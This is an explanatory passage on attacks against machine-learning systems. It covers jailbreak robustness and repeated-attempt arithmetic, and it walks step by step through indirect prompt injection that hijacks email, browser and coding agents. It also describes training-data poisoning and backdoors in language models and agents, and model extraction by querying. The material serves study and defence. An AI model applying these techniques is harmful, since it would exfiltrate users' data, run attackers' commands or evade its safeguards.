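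The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, came from questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic grades these strictly, so some answers counted as failures even though they discouraged drug use. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi found that the next version did worse still on some of these measures, but suspected that the model was often right and the grading wrong. For Fable 5.1, adding the system prompt removed nearly all of the difference from Fable 5. Developers who build on the model without that prompt don't get this benefit.

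Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker, so a newer model isn't always more robust. Still, Gray Swan's attacker put 200 harmful or borderline questions to Fable 5.1 in conversation and got useful information on only two, both borderline. The evidence supports an improvement since 2025 against typical attacks but is less informative about the worst case. 0DIN quotes Anthropic's suspicion that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance.

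### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

The difference between the average and the worst case matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

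| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

OpenAI reported that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections. If each attempt independently had a 0.01% chance of success, an attacker who automated 1,000 attempts would have about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak tests therefore count the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

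Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do. Repeating one randomly chosen prompt 100 times leaves the chance of success at 1%, while trying 100 different prompts raises it to about 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, but will do worse if the provider closes the account after ten suspicious requests.

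Gray Swan's tests of indirect injection allow a rough comparison with the formula. Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 6.5% with 15, compared with about 8.6% if attempts were independent. For Opus 5, the rate rose from 0.4% to 4.8%, compared with a predicted 5.8% or so. One likely reason the measured rates are lower is that scenarios differ in difficulty, and extra attempts add little where the model is hardly vulnerable. Still, 15 attempts made success more than ten times as likely as one attempt for both models.

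## What is added when a language model reads files, sees images and acts?

An email assistant takes in text from anyone who knows the user's address, and its software acts on what the model writes. A stranger can therefore send one message and cause the assistant to do something in the user's account. This is indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking. It works in steps:

1. The attacker sends an email that contains an instruction to the assistant alongside ordinary text.
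2. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The software fetches the new messages and adds them to the model's input, in the same channel as the user's request.
3. The model continues the text. If the attacker's instruction has enough influence, the model writes a command for one of its tools, such as forwarding last month's messages to an outside address.
4. The software carries out the command with the user's permissions. The mail server receives a valid request from the user's own account and accepts it.
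5. The result goes back to the model, which may then finish the summary.

Anthropic gives a similar example and points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If the email worked on one assistant in 1,000, sending it to 100,000 users would compromise about 100 of them, and each account would receive only one suspicious message.

A spam filter outputs one of two labels even when it is fooled, and its developer decided in advance what happens after each. A wrong label can do great damage if the classifier controls a car's brakes, but the attacker can only trigger responses that the developer built in. A language model assistant with tools can output any command the tools accept, with any address, search term or file name, so an attacker can choose what the assistant does.

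### Harm grows with permissions

If the assistant can only read messages and write summaries, an injection can make a summary false or incomplete, and the harm depends on what the user does next. Permission to mark messages as read makes this worse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user could miss the deadline even though nothing had left the mailbox.

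An injection needs access to private data and a way to send it out to leak mail. An assistant that can open web pages can send data out without an email tool by putting it into the address of a page on the attacker's server, which records every address that visitors request. The security company Radware found that a single email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak Gmail data without the user clicking anything. BeyondMachines' *Service-Side prompt injection exfiltration vulnerability reported in ChatGPT's Deep Research Agent* describes this attack, called ShadowLeak, as working on the service's side, so monitoring the user's own computer would be little help.

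An attacker can do much more with an agent that can run programs. In 2026, researchers at Salt Labs connected the agent Manus to Gmail and tested it. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus warned the user that their first hidden instruction was malicious. The researchers concluded that it had started to follow the instruction before a safety check stopped it. They then sent a harmless piece of JavaScript written in an obscure notation. Manus apparently ran the code while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards. The researchers could therefore run code inside the agent's environment. They reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

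An earlier attack on Manus gave a researcher full control of the agent's machine, including any documents and secrets on it. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how an injection made the agent find the password of a development server on the machine and send it, with the server's address, to an outside website. The researcher then used them to log in.

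Coding agents run programs as part of their normal work. Researchers at AimLabs found that one piece of outside text could cause code to run on the computers of people using the code editor Cursor. CyberScoop reported that Cursor released a fix a day after hearing of the problem. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) asked Anthropic's coding agent only to summarise a repository containing a simple README file. In some of ten trials, the agent ran untrusted code without asking. In two it inspected the code more carefully and refused, and in four the safety classifiers reacted. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a harmless request doesn't limit what the agent may do.

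Many people have already granted the necessary permissions. A 2026 Menlo report quoted by TechRadar found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts.

The user may not notice an attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls an injection covert if it succeeds and leaves no trace in the agent's final answer. According to the paper, whether an injection stays covert depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. Suppose the user asks for a summary and an injection tells the agent to forward mail. If the agent forwards the mail and stops, the missing summary is a warning, but if it then writes the summary, the user gets what they asked for. The paper introduces an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task, and this attack had the highest covert success rate of those compared on four models. The tests covered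 only single requests, so a user might still notice something later in a longer conversation.

### Other ways in

Attackers can also reach the model's input through calendar invitations. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Israeli researchers used them to hijack Google's Gemini assistant. Other routes require different things from the attacker.

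**Retrieved documents.** Many assistants search a company's files for passages related to a question and add the best matches to the model's input. An attacker who can edit a shared folder has to write a passage that matches a likely question and influences the model. Once in the folder, the passage can affect everyone who asks that question.

A browser agent may read text from a web page's author, advertisers and commenters. The security firm Trail of Bits found four injection techniques that could make Perplexity's Comet browser assistant send out private Gmail data. The techniques imitated security checks, system instructions and requests from the user.

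The software around a browser agent can also be vulnerable. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude's extension waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks but didn't check whether the click came from the user. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, it read the data without alerting them. The attack exploited an ordinary programming error and didn't need to get a hidden instruction past the model. The error mattered so much because the agent had access to the user's accounts.

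**Tool descriptions.** The model chooses between tools by reading a short description of each, often written by the tool's supplier. An instruction placed in a description enters the model's input whenever the software lists the tools, even if the model never uses that tool. A user who checks only the tool's results would miss the instruction.

**Stored memory** lets an assistant carry notes about the user from one conversation to the next. Suppose an injection in an email gets the assistant to save a note that invoices from a certain supplier need no approval. The note can still influence the assistant weeks later, after the user has deleted the email. Constantin lists this attack, called memory poisoning, as one of four kinds of attack on agents that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

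An attacker may also want to read an agent's memory. In November 2026, the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could extract private conversations and stored memories from Muse, Meta's personal agent, without triggering an approval request. According to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* page, the attack could be extended to the login credentials Muse stores for connected accounts. The laboratory demonstration stayed within one user's cloud machine, and NebuSec says the Muse team has fixed every weakness involved.

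**Other agents** can pass an injection on, because one agent's output may be another's input. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2024 work on injections that spread this way, like computer worms. If each hijacked assistant sends the message to *c* new assistants and a share *p* of them follow it, each hijacking causes *c × p* more on average. With 50 recipients and a 1% success rate, the average is 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. At 4% it is 2, and new cases double at each step until the worm runs short of new recipients.

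### What pictures add

A model that accepts pictures combines two attack surfaces. An attacker can put written instructions in a picture, as in an email, and can also add a computed pattern to its pixels, as in attacks on image classifiers.

An attacker needs less skill to use written instructions. In *Meta AI Indirect Prompt Injection*, ElVec10 (2026) made a picture of a raffle ticket. Below the visible design was a faint line of text that asked for help finding something in an inbox. When a user uploaded the picture with the short message the ticket told them to type, Meta AI treated the faint line as the user's request and showed a genuine window asking for access to their Gmail or Outlook account. That access would go to the assistant, so the attacker would still need another step to read any mail.

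Trail of Bits also attacked Gemini and other products through the software that shrinks images. An attacker can arrange the pixels so that an instruction is readable only in the smaller version, and a user who inspects the original may find nothing wrong.

A pixel pattern doesn't need to contain any words. A typical model cuts a picture into patches and converts each one into a list of numbers, which it processes together with the tokens of the text. An attacker with the model's weights can therefore use gradients, as with an image classifier, to make a chosen answer more likely. If *x* is the picture, *q* the user's request and *y_1* to *y_T* the tokens of the answer the attacker wants, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that minimises

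*L(δ) = −Σ log P(y_t | x + δ, q, y_1, …, y_(t−1))*, with every *|δ_i| ≤ ε*

Projected gradient descent can search for this change to the picture, though not for changes to whole tokens of text. If the chosen answer is a tool command, the picture acts as a prompt injection, and a filter that searches it for written instructions will find none.

An attacker without the weights has to rely on patterns transferring from other models. M-Attack-V2 showed that patterns can transfer to commercial systems such as GPT-6 Astra. But it made the models misperceive a picture, which is probably easier than making them write an exact command, so its success rates are weak evidence of how often a pixel-based injection would work on an agent.

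Agents that control a computer through screenshots are a better test of how models handle pictures in actual use, although the attacks here consist of readable text. Dziemian and colleagues ran eight scenarios in which attackers could place text in sidebars, adverts and similar parts of simulated web pages. The attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for agents that used text-based tools and 2.51% for coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable on screen tasks (16.2%) than with text-based tools (8.9%), but most other models were less vulnerable on screen tasks, so adding pictures doesn't weaken every model equally.

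### How often do the attacks work?

The results above come from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. An attempt succeeded if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most successful strategy, at 4.3%, was presenting false reasoning as the model's own. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding about style.

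Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which command they had to get the model to issue. However, the averages include failed attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker could do better. Even Opus 4.5 was successfully attacked at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The 44 attacks in the collection that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses therefore does best to develop the attack on the most resistant model available.

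Attack success rates for newer models vary widely. In December 2026, Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, launched a public tracker that allows up to 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 2.3% and 2.5% against Google's two Gemini 4 models, the lowest on the tracker, and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, which Anthropic reported in September, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate for the best model from another company was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported rates of 4.7% for one attempt and 33.6% for ten on a Gray Swan test in November 2025. The attacks have changed since then, so better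 models may explain only part of the difference.

The benchmark and Anthropic's browser test both reuse attacks that people developed against other models. Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and could make many more attempts. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The extra safeguards inspect material for injections before the model acts on it and, in the browser test, also check the model's actions.

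| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Extra safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Screen control, Shade | 200 | Off or on | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
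| Browser, reused attacks | 10 | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser, reused attacks | 10 | On | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the benchmark's coding tests, only 0.3% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, but Shade, a stronger attacker, succeeded in 36 of 40 coding scenarios with the safeguards on. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because a real attacker rarely knows the target so well or gets 200 attempts unnoticed. The result is still a reason not to treat a low success rate for known attacks as a property of the model.

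The settings in which a model is most vulnerable also vary. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a coding test. When the model controlled a screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Seven months later, Fable 5.1 resisted attacks far better in screen control than in coding in the Shade tests.

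Fable 5.1's poor coding result came from a separate safeguard that sends requests to the older Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags them as possible hacking. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. But an attacker can benefit from wording that triggers the classifier, because the request then goes to a model that is easier to attack.

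## Who can tamper with what each kind of model learns?

Poisoning changes the model itself, so the damage can affect everyone who uses it. Evasion and prompt injection leave the model unchanged, even when a false note stays in an assistant's memory.

Suppose a simple spam filter scores each message and sets its threshold midway between the average scores of known good mail and known spam. If these averages are 2 and 8, the threshold is 5, and anything above it goes to the junk folder. The training set contains 100 good messages. An attacker adds 25 messages that score 12 and gets them labelled good. The average for good mail rises to (100 × 2 + 25 × 12) / 125 = 4, and the threshold rises to 6. The attacker can now get spam that scores 5.5 into the inbox without changing the filter's code.

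In a larger training set with 10,000 good messages, the same 25 messages would move the threshold only to about 5.01, so the attacker has to send more poison as the provider collects more mail. Extreme scores are also easy to spot, and the provider could remove all 25 messages by throwing out any "good" message that scores above 8. The attacker could use messages that score 7 instead, but these would raise the threshold only to 5.5.

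Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading traffic to a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Nelson and colleagues later attacked spam filters by filling spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked wanted messages.

Other researchers calculated which examples would do the most damage to support vector machines and linear regression. If *D* is the clean training data, *P* the poison and *V* the data on which the attacker wants errors, the attacker looks for the *P* that maximises

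*L(V; θ_P)*, where *θ_P = argmin_θ L(D ∪ P; θ)*

The second expression gives the parameters that the model would learn from the combined data. The attacker therefore has to work out what the model would learn after each change to the poison, which may require knowing the model and its data. Mislabeling examples doesn't require this knowledge, but the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the training set to make the whole model unreliable.

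### Models that keep learning from their users

Retraining on new data weakened old evasion attacks in elShehaby and Matrawy's tests of network detectors. It also gives a poisoner repeated chances to influence the model and see what happened. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involve systems of this kind:

- Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it learn from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.
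- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier, so that it would let other malicious messages through.
- Someone uploaded many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led VirusTotal's service to misclassify that family.

The attackers acted after the first release and relied on the system to learn from what they sent. Industrial control systems can have the same weakness. The attack detectors in these systems often retrain as sensor readings drift, so an attacker who gradually introduces false readings can teach a detector to treat them as normal.

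A provider can test a retrained model on trusted examples before putting it into use. A drop in accuracy usually exposes poison that makes the model worse overall. In an early defence, Nelson and colleagues tested the effect of each training example and left out any that reduced accuracy when added. Poison aimed at a few inputs is harder to find, since accuracy on everything else may not change.

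Voting among classifiers can limit the damage from poisoned training examples without identifying them. Suppose a provider splits the training data into 101 parts, trains a classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. Each added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 classifiers label a message as spam and 31 label it as good, an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned examples, in 20 different parts, to reverse the result. Such a guarantee is rare in this field, but each classifier learns from only about 1% of the data, so it may be less accurate.

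### Backdoors in neural networks

A backdoor avoids the drop in accuracy that gives other poisoning away. In 2017, Gu and colleagues showed how to plant one in an image classifier with an attack called BadNets. For the traffic-sign camera, it could work as follows:

1. The attacker adds a small yellow square to 100 photographs of stop signs and labels them "speed limit".
2. The developer trains the network on these photographs along with thousands of ordinary ones. The network learns what signs look like, and also that a yellow square means "speed limit".
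3. The developer tests the network on photographs without yellow squares, and it does as well as a clean one.
4. The attacker puts a yellow square on a real stop sign.

The sticker attacks on finished networks required the attacker to compute a pattern that exploited the network. Here the attacker chooses the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it, so the trigger can be an everyday object. Wenger and colleagues used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

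Classical models can also learn backdoors. Severi and colleagues planted them in malware classifiers that included random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines as well as neural networks. But a backdoor is hard to hide in a small linear model. If a downloaded spam filter gives a nonsense word a weight of −10, anyone who reads the list of weights can see it, but nobody can read a neural network's millions of weights this way.

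Severi's attack was also a *clean-label* attack, in which the poisoned examples carry correct labels. This suits an attacker who can upload files but can't control how antivirus products label them. With images, an attacker can slightly alter a photograph of a dog so that a network's internal representation of it resembles that of a particular cat photograph. A person checking the data sees a dog labelled "dog" and keeps it, but training on it pushes the network towards classifying the cat photograph as a dog. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than those with false labels.

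In *federated learning*, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. An attacker who controls one of these devices can tamper with the model without adding anything to a shared dataset. With 100 phones, each phone's change normally counts for a hundredth of the average, but the attacker can cancel this out by multiplying their change by 100 before sending it. The server can cap the size of each change or reject unusual ones, but attackers can design changes that pass these checks, and caps usually reduce accuracy. Most backdoors planted this way fade if the attacker's devices stop taking part.

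Developers can search for a backdoor in the training data or in the finished network. One method groups the training pictures by how the network represents them, because poisoned pictures may form their own cluster. Another, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small pattern that makes the network assign almost any picture to the same class. If developers find a backdoor, they may be able to repair the network by training it further or removing some neurons.

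Most of these methods were built for image classifiers and assume a fixed trigger, such as the same square in the same place. They are less suited to triggers that change from picture to picture, and Severi and colleagues found that some methods for cleaning the data failed on their malware backdoors. There may be no general solution. A network learns to use the yellow square as it would any other feature that reliably predicts the label, and Khaddaj and colleagues showed that without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

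### Language models and the open web

A large language model goes through several stages of training, and different people supply the data for each.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Who might tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Huge amounts of text, much of it from the web | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page |
| Instruction tuning | Example requests with suitable answers | The people who write the examples |
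| Preference training | Ratings of the model's answers | The people who give the ratings |
| Later fine-tuning by another company | That company's documents and examples | Its staff, customers or data suppliers |

Developers usually control the later datasets more closely than the web text. However, Souly, Rando and colleagues warn that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write examples.

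An attacker can get material into pretraining data by buying expired web domains. Some public image collections contain only links, so the new owner of a domain can replace the images that its links point to. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that about $60 would have bought enough domains to poison 0.01% of either of two large collections. The publisher can prevent this by listing a cryptographic hash (a kind of fingerprint) for each file, so that users can detect replacements. Hashes don't help if the material was already poisoned when the publisher collected it.

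Comment sections don't require buying anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they replaced existing comments with poison in copies of these pages, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters of one open training pipeline. The overall chance is

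*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013*, or 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to try to poison about 190,000 pages. Automated posting could reach that many, but Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, and some sites may block such comments. They also ruled out automated advertisements, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

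### How many documents does a backdoor need?

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. To test this, the team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, and repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

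The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it met a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. As Anthropic explains, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents through the training data. They then gave each model 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output:

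*perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)))*

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the output and *y_t* is the token at position *t*. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training for every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed on any model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

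This differs greatly from the spam filter with the midway threshold, where more good mail diluted the poison. Clean text probably dilutes a backdoor very little because almost none of it contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. During fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

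The study has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little damage, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also didn't put the poisoned pretrained models through the later training stages. In a separate test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Anthropic adds that getting material into a dataset was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than writing enough documents.

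### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, added the missing stages and tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program the attacker had chosen.

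They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in the user's own request. The table gives the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
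| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and their ordinary performance matched that of clean models. Poison that described the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than poison written as imitation conversations, which would have been easier to filter out.

This backdoor needed far more poison than the gibberish one. At the same average document length, 0.1% of the training data is about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but this was measured on a single 4-billion-parameter model. It would therefore be wrong to assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

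Graf and colleagues got the opposite result for model size. Their poison made models favour one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it raised the preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After clean instruction tuning, the effect fell to 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest.

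The difference may come from what the models learned from the poisoned data. A general preference can show up in any conversation, so clean examples have a chance to change it, but those examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. The two groups also used different training data and methods, and neither tested a model close to the size of commercial ones.

### Poison that is already on the web

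Some website owners now serve false material to AI crawlers in protest at the use of their work for training. Zhang and colleagues studied the output of several tools that generate such material. One, Poison Fountain, produces text and code with deliberate mistakes. Three reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of its code, such as calls to functions that don't exist. The filters of StarCoder2, an open pipeline for code, check whether code is well formed but not whether it is correct, and they passed 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub.

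Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text passed, depending on the pipeline. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that ran tools of this kind. Most came from a tool built to trap crawlers in an endless maze of pages, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues also found one page from the maze in FineWeb, a training dataset that developers can download. This shows that the material can reach training data, but they didn't train any models on it, so its effect is unknown.

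Artists have a similar tool for **image generators**, called Nightshade. It alters a picture so slightly that people see little difference, but a generator that trains on it learns the wrong link between words and images. Zhang and colleagues report earlier findings that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL. So few may be enough because only a small part of the training set illustrates any one prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but developers can weaken this kind of protection by adapting their training or even by enlarging the pictures with ordinary software first.

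Developers of language models can also process the data before training. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a model rewrite training text to remove harmful wording. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, because a faithful rewrite preserves meaning. They suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. These measures depend on the text's source, so they can work even when poisoned text is well written.

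The voting defence is much harder to use here because a provider can afford to train 101 small spam filters but not 101 large language models. Testing a defence is also harder because, as Rando and colleagues point out, the poisoner's goal may be as vague as spreading misinformation.

### Downloaded models

Many developers start with a model that someone else trained, and simply loading the model's file can be dangerous. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save both classical models and neural networks, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these instructions can also make the computer run other code. Loading a malicious file may therefore give an attacker control of the developer's machine, whether the file contains a small logistic regression or a language model with billions of weights.

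This is an ordinary software problem, so the usual precautions help. Developers can scan files from strangers, open them on an isolated machine, and use formats such as safetensors, which store the model's numbers without any code to run. They also have to check any separate program that comes with the model.

None of this finds a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is made of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model. A digital signature can confirm who published a file, but not that the publisher was honest or had clean training data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that defences applied after training need access to the weights and a small set of clean data. A company that downloads a model has access to its weights, but one that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't.

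Further training offers only partial protection against backdoors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reduced a planted backdoor's success rate from 100% to 44% in a 7-billion-parameter agent and to 55% in a 3-billion-parameter one. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 81% and 74% of the time, respectively. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found a larger gap between standard and persistent backdoors. After two rounds of fine-tuning, one standard backdoor kept only 4% of its effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while one designed to persist kept nearly all of it.

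Nobody has a reliable way to remove such backdoors from deployed language models, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating the model as an untrusted part of the system. For a spam filter, this could mean keeping blocked messages where users can find them. For an agent, Hu and colleagues suggest checking each command before it runs and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. These checks don't depend on recognising the trigger, so they can stop a harmful command even when the trigger is an ordinary file path.

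## What secrets can be drawn out of each kind of model?

An attacker can also try to extract secrets from a model without changing it. The secret may be the model itself, which its owner paid to develop, or its training data. These require different attacks and defences, and a model that is easy to copy may reveal very little about any one person in its training data. A language model can also leak text it was given only for the current conversation.

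### Solving for a small model

Services that run a logistic regression often return a probability along with the label. An attacker can turn this probability *p* back into the sum the model computed, because the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal *b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2* for a model with two inputs. Three queries are then enough to recover the whole model:

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
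|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w_1* = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | *w_2* = −2 |

The attacker can check the result with a fourth query. For (1, 1) the log-odds should be −1, so the service should return 0.269.

A logistic regression with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one constant, so *d* + 1 independent queries recover it. With two inputs, the queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough, but replacing (0, 1) with (2, 0) would only repeat what the attacker already knew about *w_1*. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most for the logistic regressions they tested. At the price Google then charged, each theft would have cost less than ten cents, however much data the owner had used for training. They also copied models on Amazon's and BigML's services,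 targeting models they had trained in their own accounts.

Hiding the probabilities slows this attack but doesn't stop it. Tramèr and colleagues used labels alone to build copies that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, though some models took up to 100 times as many queries.

Equations don't help against a decision tree, whose output changes in jumps, so the researchers used the output to identify the path that an input had taken. Suppose a version of the earlier fraud model, with thresholds at 900 euros and 30 days, returns 0.80 for large payments from new accounts, 0.15 for large payments from older accounts, and 0.10 for smaller payments. The attack, called path-finding, works as follows:

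1. The attacker sends a payment of 950 euros from a ten-day-old account and gets 0.80.
2. They change only the amount, halving the interval each time, until they find that the output changes at 900 euros.
3. They go back to 950 euros, change only the age of the account, and find the other threshold at 30 days.
4. They repeat the search from the inputs that returned 0.10 and 0.15, until no new outputs appear.

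Copying a decision tree this way relies on different leaves giving different outputs, which was common because services returned probabilities to many decimal places. Some services also accepted inputs with missing values and returned the output at the point where the tree needed the missing value, which exposed the tree's upper branches. On BigML, 1,150 queries produced a copy of a credit-scoring tree that matched the original on every input tested.

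A random forest's output no longer identifies one path, but an attacker can still query the forest to label a set of examples and train a copy on the answers. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested this attack with 1,000 to 10,000 queries and found linear models easier to copy than forests. The best copies of linear models matched the original's answer on 96.22% of inputs.

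### Why attackers imitate large networks

The equation method works on a small neural network, but the equations are not linear, so the attacker has to search for a solution and may settle on a wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters. With 11,125 queries, five for each parameter, their copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. A large language model has billions of unknown parameters, and many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the output.

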